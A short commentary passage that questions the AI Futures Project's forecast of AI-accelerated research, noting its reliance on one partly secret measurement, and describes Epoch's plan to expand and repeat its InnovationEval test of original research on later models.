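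The AI Futures Project's main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is a single, partly secret measurement, so a large revision based on it deserves caution. The forecast is at least easy to test. Epoch plans to expand InnovationEval, its test of original research, and repeat it on later models. If the forecast is right, models in 2027 should be able to invent methods as good as SDPO without having seen them, and report honestly how well they work.
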